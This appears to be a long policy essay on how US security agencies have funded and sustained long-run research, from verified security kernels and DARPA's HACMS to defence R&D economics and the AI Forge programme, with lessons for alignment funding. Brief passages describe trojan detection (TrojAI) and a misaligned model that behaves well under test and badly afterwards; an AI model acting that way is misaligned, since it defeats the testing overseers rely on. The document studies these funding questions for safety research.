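Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts in a secure state will stay secure if every change obeys the rules. A designer therefore only has to check each possible change, not every sequence of changes.

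The theorem's value depended on the definition it used. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that answers any request by moving every file and every user to the lowest classification. Anyone can then read anything, yet McLean claimed that the theorem still applied. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model. Like the robotic arm that only seemed to grasp an object, System Z meets the stated requirement without achieving its purpose.

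Real computers also leaked information in ways the definition did not cover. Suppose a program with access to secrets and a program without it can both open the same harmless file. The second program cannot write to the file while the first is reading it, so the first can send a message, one bit at a time, by reading the file or leaving it alone. Designers found they could slow such channels but not remove them all.

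In the 1970s, security agencies gave a series of grants to SRI International, a California research institute that led early work on proof. One SRI group spent seven years on a "provably secure" operating system and wrote a 400-page specification. In its 1980 report, the group suggested that "potentially secure" might be a better name.

The Air Force group that had started much of this research suddenly lost its funding in 1976. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that its superiors may not have seen why one service should solve a problem that the whole Defense Department shared. Alignment research could easily lose funding for the same reason, since every agency that uses AI would benefit from the research and each could leave the others to pay for it.

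Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's work on computer security, revived the effort from the Pentagon in 1978 and made proof his main technical priority. He wanted open research and ordinary commercial products, and proposed a new centre under the civilian Commerce Department. NSA director Bobby Inman threatened to go to the president to stop it. The two men settled on a separate centre inside the NSA. The centre gradually lost its independence, and by 1990 the NSA had merged the centre's research and evaluation work into its older, more secretive branch for protecting communications.

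Secrecy had been a problem from the start. Researchers with NSA grants could not openly say who funded them. Once the new centre endorsed a tool for writing proofs, the tool came under export controls, and its developers had to convert it to run on Multics, an operating system that desktop machines were displacing.

In the 1980s, the Pentagon published the Orange Book, a set of security grades for computer systems. The highest grade, A1, required a proof that a system's design was secure. Officials had expected to add a higher grade for proofs about the finished program, but they never did because such proofs took too long. On one early project, trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. A later kernel from the computer company DEC had almost 50,000 statements. At that speed, one person would have needed 33 to 100 years to check it, counting each statement as a line.

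The Orange Book, a strict Pentagon standard for computer security, is a precedent for using such a standard to create lasting demand for AI safety research. It created some demand for proofs, but secure systems struggled commercially. Honeywell earned the first A1 rating in 1985 but sold fewer than 30 of the rated systems and never broke even. DEC cancelled its security kernel after successful user trials, partly because export controls would have hindered sales even to NATO allies. Evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Government buyers asked for strong security, then waived the requirement when they saw cheaper, newer machines.

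After the Cold War, defence cuts pushed the armed forces further towards ordinary commercial software, but MacKenzie and Pottinger think the field was already fragmenting for internal reasons. They expected people building safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, to take the lead in proof, and Europe to play a larger part. MacKenzie's later book, *Mechanizing Proof*, tells the longer story. Clayton's review, *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, describes the book as an account of how program verification "came to promise so much and deliver so little."

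Other sponsors sustained parts of the field. The NSA had paid for SRI's main method in the 1970s, but SRI used its own money to develop a successor, PVS. SRI's *Formal software methods* describes PVS as one of the world's most widely used tools of its kind. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the National Science Foundation funded most theoretical computer science, including nearly 400 projects in computational theory by 1980. Mission-oriented agencies such as DARPA tended not to fund theory directly.

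DARPA returned to the subject in the 2010s with a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter, which a hostile "red team" could take over remotely. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using mathematical methods, according to DARPA (2025). They then applied the approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In the final trial, the red team's attack on the helicopter failed while it was in flight with two test pilots on board. Much of the security came from seL4, a small verified kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA.

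Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers proved the critical parts correct and confined the rest to compartments where a fault could do little harm, so they did not have to rebuild everything. This made proof practical, which it had not been for the designers of the 1980s, who were trying to verify large and complicated kernels. One HACMS project, which included NICTA and Boeing, cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

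HACMS ended in April 2017, as DARPA programmes are designed to do. Fisher mentions that some organisations began to adopt its methods and that it inspired a clause in a defence authorisation act. These are the judgements of the sponsor and its former manager, but the helicopter trial was a real achievement. It came more than forty years after the Air Force panel's report and relied on tools that had matured while American security agencies were paying less attention to the field. A field can evidently survive a long gap in security funding if universities, companies and foreign institutes continue the work.

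### Why the outcomes differed

The scores below are judgements. A programme that did well at one time and badly at another counts as "partly".

| Test | Nuclear test detection | Bomb survivors | AEC reactor safety | Program proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Partly: from 1959 into the 1990s, with large swings | Yes: since 1947 | Partly: it outlived the AEC | No: cut in 1976, and again after the Cold War |
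| Direction | Partly: money moved from research to monitoring systems | Yes | No: the breeder allegedly came first | Partly: officials gave up on proofs of finished code |
| Openness | Mostly: scientists used the records to study earthquakes | Yes: regular published reports | No: researchers could not speak freely to regulators | Partly: hidden sponsors and export controls |
| People | Partly: many leading seismologists avoided the 1990s grants | Partly: recruitment was hard and most Americans left after two years | Unknown | Partly: work moved to safety-critical systems |
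| Succession | Yes for the network, weakly for university grants | Yes: two governments share the cost | Yes, after Congress intervened | Partly: others paid until DARPA returned |

The AEC paid for both the survivor study and the reactor tests, so a difference in sponsor cannot explain why they fared so differently. Who managed the work probably mattered more. The National Academy of Sciences ran the survivor study and had no product to defend, while Shaw, who oversaw the reactor tests, was also trying to build a breeder reactor. The comparison is imperfect, because the survivor study cost only a few million dollars a year and bad findings from Hiroshima did not immediately threaten any power station, as bad findings about emergency cooling did.

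The seismographs and the list of survivors were also hard to abandon. Each year of records made the earlier ones more useful, and nobody could fill a gap later. Both had users outside the security agencies, including earthquake scientists and the bodies that set radiation limits. The proof tools of the 1970s had neither advantage. Fewer than 200 people could use them well, and if work stopped for a year, a later group could rebuild whatever was lost. Alignment theory is more like the proof tools in this respect.

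Four cases are too few to show how often security agencies sustain such work. All are American, all began during the Cold War, and all are prominent enough to have attracted historians. The survivor study may be a poor guide to AI because the two explosions it examines happened once, so a careful measurement from 1960 is still useful today. Computer security researchers worked on technology that kept changing, though much more slowly than AI models do. DEC began planning its secure kernel for shared computers in 1981, and by the time customers could try it in 1989, most of them were moving to workstations.

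## What do economists find when they measure defence research spending?

Economists have found that defence research money tends to increase private research spending, at least for some years, and that one wartime programme affected for decades where Americans invented things. They cannot yet tell whether defence research makes the wider economy more productive in the long run. When the US Air Force ran two kinds of grant competition side by side, winning helped firms that proposed their own projects more than firms that answered detailed military requests.

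The histories of accelerators, seismographs and security kernels cover a handful of famous programmes. Economists can compare hundreds of budget changes or thousands of firms, but they must rely on outcomes they can count, such as patents, new companies and productivity. Those measures would capture little of the value of the study of atomic bomb survivors, on which governments partly base radiation limits. None of the economists measured whether a safety programme kept its original purpose, so their evidence on that question is indirect.

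Governments do not allocate research money at random, which makes its effects hard to measure. If they favour industries that are already growing, the money will look more effective than it is, and if they support failing ones, it will look less effective. Economists therefore look for changes in funding that had little to do with how the research or the industry was going to develop.

### Does defence money attract private research?

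When a government pays for research, firms might cut their own research spending or increase it. Economists call an increase crowding in. In *The intellectual spoils of war*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023) tested this with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Military research budgets depend largely on wars and threats, and some industries receive much more of this money than others. The researchers used these facts to predict how much defence research money each industry would receive, then checked whether private research followed the predicted changes.

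This method, known as an instrumental variable, works if a military build-up affects private research only through research funding. But a build-up can also bring weapons orders, and a firm that expects orders has a reason to do more research even without the funding. That would make the funding look more effective than it was.

Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in government-funded research increased privately funded research by 5% to 6% on average. The figure in an early draft was 4.3%, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2019), so the result depends somewhat on the details of the analysis.

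Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on research in an industry, and firms there spend $200 million of their own. If the government raises its spending by 10%, or $10 million, firms raise theirs by 5% to 6%, or $10 million to $12 million. The industry's total research spending then grows by $20 million to $22 million. With the earlier estimate of 4.3%, firms would add $8.6 million.

The effect per dollar depends on how much firms were already spending. If they had been spending only $20 million, the same $10 million of public money would lead them to spend another $1 million to $1.2 million. If they had been spending $10 billion, as in an industry like AI where private spending far exceeds public spending, the same calculation gives an increase of at least $500 million. That is hard to believe, and it shows why an average across many industries is a poor guide to an unusual one.

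Crowding in also does not necessarily help the subject that the government wanted to support. If a defence grant for alignment led an AI company to spend more on making its models capable, the extra spending would still count as crowding in. Moretti and colleagues also found that government funding in one country raises private research in the same industry in other countries. A programme that a government justifies by competition with other countries could therefore increase research in those countries too.

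The extra private research may not last. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 in research appropriations for the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and their predecessors. They used budget documents, congressional reports and newspapers to work out why Congress had made each change. They set aside 46 that were reactions to short-term economic conditions, such as the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the others had longer-term aims, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer.

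Fieldhouse and Mertens then tracked what happened over the 15 years after each change, adjusting for earlier trends in productivity, share prices and other possible predictors of growth. They measured research capital, the accumulated stock of past research minus what has become outdated. For every dollar that an increase in appropriations added to defence research capital, private research capital rose by up to 85 cents after about five years. It later fell as much as 88 cents below its expected level. Estimates this far ahead are uncertain, but they would fit with those of Moretti and colleagues if firms add research soon after the government does and cut back later.

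Increases in defence research funding did not generally reduce funding for civilian agencies. Civilian research capital rose by up to 93 cents for each dollar of defence research capital, perhaps because the same scares, such as Sputnik, often prompt Congress to fund both. This is reassuring about national budgets, but Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at whole agencies, so they would not have detected shifts within individual fields, such as microbiologists switching from soil bacteria to anthrax within the National Institutes of Health.

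### How long do the effects last?

Fieldhouse and Mertens also come closest in this literature to testing how long research money lasts. After both defence and civilian increases, spending rose for several years and then partly fell back. After defence increases, the later cuts affected basic research, applied research and product development, at universities as well as companies. After civilian increases, the cuts fell mainly on development, and basic research stayed above its earlier path for the whole 15 years.

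Basic research also received a larger share of civilian increases than of defence increases. Of each dollar that a civilian increase added to yearly spending at its peak, up to 32 cents went to basic research. With a defence increase, up to 66 cents went to development. These are averages over about seventy years, and a defence programme designed to support long-run work might do better. Still, they support the critics, who doubt that security budgets will reliably fund research with distant uses.

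Research on the Second World War shows a different kind of persistence. The Office of Scientific Research and Development funded dozens of wartime programmes and started the work on atomic fission, and the government dissolved it after the war. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected data on every invention the office had funded. They compared places and technologies that had received a lot of this money with those that had received less, before and after the war. The office was trying to win a war rather than develop local economies, so its choices are more useful for this comparison than ordinary regional grants would be.

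Gross and Sampat found that the wartime research created clusters of invention across the country, along with more high-technology companies and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, about 25 years after the office closed, apparently because inventors and companies benefit from being near others in the same field, so a place that gets ahead attracts more of them.

The office probably chose many places that were already strong, and some of them might have pulled ahead without its contracts. The military also kept paying for research throughout the Cold War, so the decades after 1945 do not show what happens when security funding stops. In a companion paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war.

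The wartime money affected what Americans invented as well as where. In a 2020 version of the study, Gross and Sampat concluded that the money permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies the office had funded. This finding supports historians who think military money redirected research, although patents are a better record of inventions than of the questions physicists asked.

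AI safety might follow a similar path. If the first large security budgets pay mostly for tests of hacking ability, companies, training courses and careers could form around those tests and continue after the budgets shrink. Early funding for interpretability could have the same lasting effect on that field.

### Is defence research less productive?

Fieldhouse and Mertens mainly studied productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. They found that an increase in civilian research appropriations large enough to raise the government's total research capital by 1% led to about 0.2% higher productivity within 15 years. Some of that gain came from roads, schools and other infrastructure, which also expanded. Without it, they estimated the direct effect of the research at 0.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 0.15%.

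*The Returns to Government R&D* finds a very high return on civilian research. In its main estimate, each extra dollar of civilian research capital adds $1.71 a year to the economy's output, with an interval of $1.07 to $2.22. Other versions of the calculation give returns of 140% to 210% a year. The paper's first version put the returns at 150% to 300%.

Estimates of defence research's direct effect on productivity ranged from −0.13% to 0.20%, depending on the method. The interval around the lowest estimate ran from −1.20% to 0.04%, and the intervals from other methods extended well above zero. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to determine whether defence research raises productivity, lowers it or has no effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy may keep military discoveries from spreading, that defence agencies may spend too much on development, or that the benefits may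 take more than 15 years to appear.

Other economists have found benefits. Moretti and colleagues report that productivity rose when defence funding led firms to do more research. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a 2025 study by Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who found that increases in military spending raised American output and productivity in the long run, and attributed the gains to the part spent on research.

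Even a correct figure for defence agencies would not be a figure for security-justified funding, because Fieldhouse and Mertens sorted the money by agency, not by the reason Congress gave for spending it. They counted NASA as civilian, although Congress created it in response to Sputnik. NASA accounted for the largest part of the extra civilian spending.

They also analysed NASA separately. Productivity rose by about the same amount whether they used only NASA's appropriations or left them out, although the estimates were less precise without NASA. Research funded partly because of rivalry with the Soviet Union thus seems to have been about as useful to the economy as other civilian research. If defence research is less productive, secrecy and the emphasis on developing weapons are more likely causes than the security justification for funding it. This is encouraging for people who want to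 use that justification to get funding for a civilian agency that publishes its results.

The evidence for this depends heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left those years out, their results for civilian research became much less certain. The space race also received unusually large funding, which few safety programmes could expect.

### Letting applicants choose the question

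The Air Force runs a grant programme for small businesses, for which it traditionally publishes very specific requests, such as one for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it added Open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared these with the older Conventional competitions, which continued alongside them.

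In both kinds, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded proposals above a cutoff that depended on its budget. A firm just above the cutoff is probably very similar to one just below it, so if the winners do better afterwards, the grant is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Howell and colleagues used it to study 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant, following them until January 2023.

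The table shows how much winning a first grant changed a firm's chances of later success, in percentage points. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% intervals based on the study's standard errors.

| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of Conventional grant | Effect of Open grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 | 20.0 (1 to 39) |
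| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 | 12.4 (1 to 24) |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 | 17.6 (4 to 31) |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 | 8.4 (3 to 14) |
| Two or more further grants from such programmes | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 (−20 to 0) |

The ranges are wide, but the Open grants did better on every measure of new technology. They were also smaller, with a first Open grant of about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the Conventional programme.

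Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms with venture capital, so differences between the applicants might explain the difference in results. However, the results barely changed when Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before applying to an Open one. Among these, winning an Open grant raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Even within the Conventional programme, grants led to more patents when the Air Force's request was less specific.

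A Conventional grant mainly helped a firm win more grants of the same kind. The evidence is weak in the table's sample but stronger in a larger sample of 21,365 proposals, where a Conventional grant raised the chance of winning another by about 3 percentage points. Anyone who judged the programme only by whether firms kept their funding would have counted this as a success. An evaluator could make the same mistake with an AI safety group that keeps winning contracts to run tests an agency has specified but never studies the questions nobody has requested.

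The programme's supporters and critics both had interests at stake. Rathje worked for the Air Force. SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology firms, complained that an early draft did not compare the Open competitions with the traditional programme, which it considered successful. The 2024 version makes that comparison. Congress had already sided with the reformers in 2022, when it required every part of the Defense Department with such a grant programme to hold at least one Open competition a year.

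The study's results are encouraging for long-run safety researchers who want to choose their own projects, but the Air Force required firms to find a military use for whatever technology they chose. One early winner was Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, which went on to win at least $756 million in defence contracts by 2023. All the projects were applied research, and venture capital is a sensible measure of success only for work that someone expects to sell. A theorist studying debate with fallible judges could have applied, but would have had three months to show how the Air Force might use the result.

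## How do agencies protect long-run research inside a security mission?

American security agencies protect long-run research by giving it a separate budget line, describing its military relevance broadly, letting scientists judge proposals, sharing the cost with civilian agencies, and hiring temporary managers with unusual freedom. Each method can fail even while the research keeps its name and some of its money. In 2025 the Trump administration promised a programme on interpretability and related subjects, and in 2026 DARPA invited universities to join the programme, now called AI Forge. It combines several of these methods, but its projects last a year at most, and its website showed no awards in late November 2026.

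### Why sponsors find research hard to supervise

Economists would describe a research grant as a principal-agent problem, in which a government agency (the principal) pays a researcher (the agent) who understands the work better than it does. Before awarding the grant, the agency cannot easily tell good researchers from bad ones, which economists call adverse selection. Afterwards, it cannot easily tell whether poor results came from a hard problem or from a researcher who neglected it, which creates a risk of moral hazard. Both difficulties are worse in long-run research, because a researcher who has worked honestly on a mistaken idea for five years can look much like one who has done nothing.

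An agency can demand frequent reports and early results. This gives researchers less chance to be idle, but it also gives them a reason to choose questions they can answer before the next review. Researchers also face a risk, because an agency can promise ten years of support and withdraw it after two.

In the 1990s, the political scientist David Guston applied this theory to American science policy and suggested that "boundary organisations" could ease the mistrust. These organisations work between politics and science, include people from both, and answer to each separately. One of Guston's examples was the office at the National Institutes of Health that helps government scientists patent and license their discoveries. Politicians could treat the licences as evidence that the research was useful, and scientists got a share of the royalties. The National Academy of Sciences had a similar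 role in the study of atomic bomb survivors, as an intermediary between the researchers and the Atomic Energy Commission.

An intermediary that answers only to the sponsor gives long-run research much weaker protection. It can save the sponsor paperwork, but it has no standing to object when priorities change.

### A separate budget line

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money into numbered categories, and category 6.1 is basic research. JASON's *S&T for National Security* (2009), a study by a group of scientists who advise the government, quotes the official definition of basic research as the search for fundamental knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", in fields related to long-term national security. Category 6.2, applied research, covers research into ways to meet a recognised, specific need. Congress provides the 6.1 money separately,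 so an officer who needs a better drone cannot simply spend the mathematics budget on it.

Officials could still put applied work under the basic research label. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005), which Congress had requested, found that they had not done so with significant amounts of money. A few years later, JASON concluded that a significant share of basic research money was supporting applied work, according to a briefing for PCAST, the president's council of science advisers. But JASON had collected no systematic data and relied mostly on interviews and its members' experience, so the 2005 finding is probably more reliable.

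More important for long-run research, both reviews described growing pressure from short-term needs. The National Research Council found that near-term military needs were putting pressure on basic research and leaving less room for "unfettered exploration", and JASON described a drift from long-term imperatives to short-term needs. A project can still count as basic research while its questions become narrower and safer, so protecting a budget does not necessarily protect the research agenda. JASON thought larger budgets alone would not fix this and wanted a stronger central office to protect basic research (6.1) money, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each ran their own programmes with relatively weak outside review.

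The definition of basic research could exclude some fundamental work on AI safety. Someone who studies how neural networks represent goals may be doing fundamental research but still have an application in mind, making AI systems safer. The National Research Council considered the "applications in mind" test useless for telling basic from applied research. It proposed asking whether the work had the potential for broad rather than specific application, a test that most alignment theory would pass more easily.

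A separate line is also easy to find when someone wants to cut it. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Basic research | All research and development | Basic research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $2.68 billion | $143 billion | 1.9% |
| 2026, planned | $2.40 billion | $210 billion | 1.1% |
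| 2027, requested | $2.14 billion | $344 billion | 0.6% |

The 2027 request includes $125 billion of mandatory spending outside the annual budget. Without it, the basic research share would be about 1%, still roughly half the 2025 figure. Total defence research funding would rise sharply under the request, so the total alone doesn't show this decline.

Small lines within the category are even more vulnerable to cuts. The Army's line for basic research on artificial intelligence and machine learning had $9.9 million in 2025 and $17.0 million in 2026. Despite enthusiasm for military AI at the time, the 2027 request contains nothing for this line or for the Army's two corresponding lines for applied research and advanced technology. The budget document gives no reason, and the Army may have moved the work to another line.

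### Relevance and peer review

A 6.1 project still needs some connection to defence, and a broad statement of relevance can provide one while leaving the research question open. Staff at the Office of Naval Research, for example, wrote the "military relevance" of Melbourne Briscoe's ocean research after funding it. Such statements work as long as everyone reads them generously. After the Mansfield Amendment, reviewers read similar statements strictly and dropped projects that had run for over a decade.

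An agency's case for long-run research is less fragile when it rests on the people the research supports instead of the discoveries expected from it. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Basic Research* (2012) argued that basic research keeps experts available who understand the science behind military technology and can help quickly in an emergency. By that argument, a mathematician's work could count as relevant whatever the current theorem is about. JASON made a related argument that the Pentagon couldn't simply buy results when it needed them, because someone has to know the field well enough to recognise and use a discovery, especially one made abroad.

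This argument fits AI well because the Pentagon buys its most capable models from companies and needs people who can judge them. It gives less support to any particular line of research, since an official who only wants to keep experts available can pay them to study something else.

Peer review helps agencies choose good researchers when officials cannot judge the work themselves. The NSA, for example, asked mathematicians to rank the proposals for its mathematics grants. Reviewers tend to favour questions that specialists find interesting, which protects a field's own priorities but can also put newcomers at a disadvantage, as young theoretical physicists found around 1970.

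The sponsor can also limit what reviewers see. Peer review protects the quality of work within a research agenda better than it protects the agenda itself, because the sponsor chooses the subject of the competition and often makes the final decision, and Congress can bypass the process by directing money to particular projects.

### Temporary managers and finite programmes

DARPA relies less on committees. It recruits programme managers from universities, companies and government, usually for three to five years, and gives them a lot of control over what to fund. Managers who will soon leave have little reason to defend the agency's past choices and can fund odd ideas that a committee would reject. But they also have only a few years to show that those ideas worked. A manager's successor may have other interests, and the programme has an end date even if the successor supports it.

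The National Research Council considered continuity essential and recommended keeping experienced managers with enough authority to direct research well. JASON believed the Pentagon was losing such people. The Federation of American Scientists, in *JASON*, quoted it as saying, "Gone are many of the technically literate program officers". Both were discussing Pentagon basic research as a whole, where a good manager might support a field for many years. DARPA managers serve short terms, which suit projects that can be finished.

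Four programmes from the late 2010s show what this approach did for AI safety. Investment was heavy at the time, and in 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years.

The Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 with a budget of about $70 million, according to a 2017 report in *Science*. Its teams built systems that gave reasons for their decisions, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. They also tested the explanations on users, since a convincing explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. David Gunning started the programme and Matt Turek later took it over. The programme also produced a public collection of software, the Explainable AI Toolkit.

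In 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to study how engineers could guarantee the safety of machines that learn. A team at Vanderbilt University developed NNV, a program that takes a range of inputs to a neural network and calculates a region that must contain every resulting output. If the region contains nothing dangerous, the network is safe for all those inputs, including ones nobody tested. Boeing provided a test problem in which a neural network used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway. NNV's method was an advance on testing examples one by one, but the calculations become very difficult for large networks, and somebody still has to define "dangerous". Researchers continued to develop NNV after the DARPA programme.

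GARD, which DARPA announced in 2019, studied attacks that fool a model with small changes to its input, such as a pattern on an object that makes a camera system misidentify it. It was meant to find general theories of defence, because attackers kept defeating defences designed for particular attacks. In December 2021 its teams released a test environment called Armory, training materials, and an expanded version of IBM's existing software for attacking and defending models.

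IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started TrojAI in 2019 to detect "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained large sets of models, some with trojans and some without, and challenged teams to tell them apart. Some detectors looked for unusual patterns in a model's internal numbers, while others searched for an input that would act as a trigger. NIST made the sets public, so other researchers can use them to test new detectors.

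TrojAI is the best example of research justified by an adversarial threat that also helps with a broader safety problem. A misaligned model that behaves well under test and badly afterwards has much in common with a model that contains a trojan, although no adversary inserted the behaviour. But NIST knew which models contained trojans because its own staff had inserted them. Nobody has such labels for misalignment that arises by accident, so a method's success on the NIST sets is only partial evidence that it would find such misalignment.

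Software and data most clearly outlived these programmes. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the armed forces, later paid for versions of tools from XAI and GARD to test its own systems. The underlying questions fared less well. In 2026, five years after XAI ended, DARPA was again asking researchers to explain what causes a model's decisions, because many existing methods could show only which features seemed to matter.

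DARPA has since started two more programmes. AIQ, which it announced in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will fail. SABER builds teams and tools for attacking military AI systems to find their weaknesses. AIQ is closer to long-run safety research, while SABER's results should have an obvious military customer. It is too early to know which will produce more lasting results.

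### The promise in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, together with NSF and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. AI control means techniques for keeping a system within limits even if its goals are wrong, and adversarial robustness means resistance to deliberate attack.

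DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's founding report, describes itself as the response to that promise. In January 2026, DARPA and its partners held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies. The report, published in June, sets out fifteen research challenges. According to the programme's web page, also titled *AI Forge*, nearly 130 universities or similar institutions responded to the first request for information.

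Project money has been slower to appear. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the notice that invited those responses, described projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards each year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public site, gave a cap of $1.5 million for the first round. In August 2026 it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By late November the site listed a second set of challenges, but it still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule and showed no awards. DARPA had started the programme, but sixteen months after the promise there was no public sign of a funded project. DARPA's programme page gives no total budget.

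DARPA says the problems AI Forge addresses are underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff, which is close to Rosenblatt and Berg's argument for public funding. It hopes the projects will reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest in the same directions. Many programmes have no such plan for continuing the work after their funding ends. For the plan to succeed, though, companies would need to find some commercial value in work that DARPA chose partly because they had neglected it.

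The language of security has not excluded long-run questions, and several of the challenges could suit long-run researchers. One is about how people can judge scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts, and how to check whether automated judges are reliable. A theorist who studies debate with fallible judges could make a good case under that challenge. NSF also describes the control research as groundwork for keeping humans in control of more capable future systems. The programme added a challenge in its second round on controlling AI systems that do research and development autonomously.

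The security mission has limited how researchers can approach some research challenges. The report calls for "operational interpretability", with benchmarks relevant to military missions. Another challenge is securing systems that keep learning after deployment, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. Whether a commander should use such a system at all is a reasonable safety question, but DARPA's position is that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make the systems secure.

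The schedule is a bigger obstacle because the agency plans to update the challenges every six months. A doctoral student who takes five years could see ten versions. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in the second round, under four headings instead of three. Frequent revision makes sense in a field that moves this fast, but it is less helpful to someone who needs three years to find out whether an idea works.

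AI Forge also gives the scientific community little say in the selection. A university may submit only one proposal per round, so administrators at a large university have to choose among many laboratories before DARPA's process begins. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the proposals and contracts, while a governing council picks the winners and later watches them demonstrate their results. Under the published procedure, Riverside Research carries out the council's choices. Although it looks like an intermediary between government and science, it would need a separate obligation to researchers to be a boundary organisation in Guston's sense.

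*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the LessWrong forum, welcomed the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. That seems a fair description of its strength, since a team with a promising method could use a year of funding and access to powerful models to test whether it works at scale.

The Pentagon can also offer longer support. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million defence grant, shared among five universities, for combining machine learning with logical reasoning. The grant averages $1.5 million a year, which is also the cap on a one-year AI Forge project. With five years, the team can hire a doctoral student and try again if its first attempt fails. Both grants have a defence justification, so the difference comes from how they are designed.

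### How much does a second sponsor help?

Joint funding with a civilian agency leaves a programme with another funder if the security agency withdraws. The civilian agency may also bring its own reviewers and its own interest in the subject, as the US Geological Survey did with earthquake records.

If a sponsor has a 10% chance of leaving each year and never comes back, its chance of staying for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a second sponsor has the same risk and the two decide independently, each has a 65% chance of leaving within ten years. The chance that both leave is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one remains is about 58%.

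That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two sponsors leave independently. Each still has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, but if half of that risk comes from events that make both leave together, such as a budget crisis, the chance that at least one remains after ten years drops to about 49%. If every departure had a shared cause, the chance would be 35%, the same as with one sponsor.

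| Two sponsors, each with a 10% yearly risk of leaving | Chance that at least one remains after ten years |
|---|---|
| They leave independently | 58% |
| Half of the risk is shared | 49% |
| All of the risk is shared | 35% |

AI Forge's two sponsors, DARPA and NSF, depend on the same president and Congress and are exposed to the same federal deficit, but their budgets don't move in step. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF by 54.7%, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). It would also cut the Pentagon's basic research by $207 million, or about 9%, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). But the defence cuts would fall on the Army, Navy and Air Force, while basic research in the defence-wide category, which includes DARPA, would rise by $13.7 million.

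Sponsors also react to each other. If one leaves, the other may take it as a sign that the research has failed, or may be unable to cover the whole cost. Each may hope that the other will pay, which is how MacKenzie and Pottinger explained the Air Force's withdrawal from computer security. A shared justification adds to the risk. Two agencies that fund a subject because of China, for example, could both lose interest if relations improved. Sponsors from different countries, or with different reasons for funding the research, would protect it better. The British Alignment Project comes closer to this, with its mix of public, corporate and philanthropic funders.

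### Who may publish, and who may take part?

Even a patient sponsor can stop research from spreading. American cryptographers and the NSA fought over this in the late 1970s, soon after university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA, which was responsible for both protecting American communications and reading foreign ones, was used to there being little outside research on cryptography.

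In July 1977 an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its cryptography conferences and publications might break arms export law. Meyer said he was writing as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers were confident they could defend the cryptographer Martin Hellman if he spoke at a conference that October, but less sure about his students, so Hellman presented their papers while they stood beside him. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted both orders after public protests.

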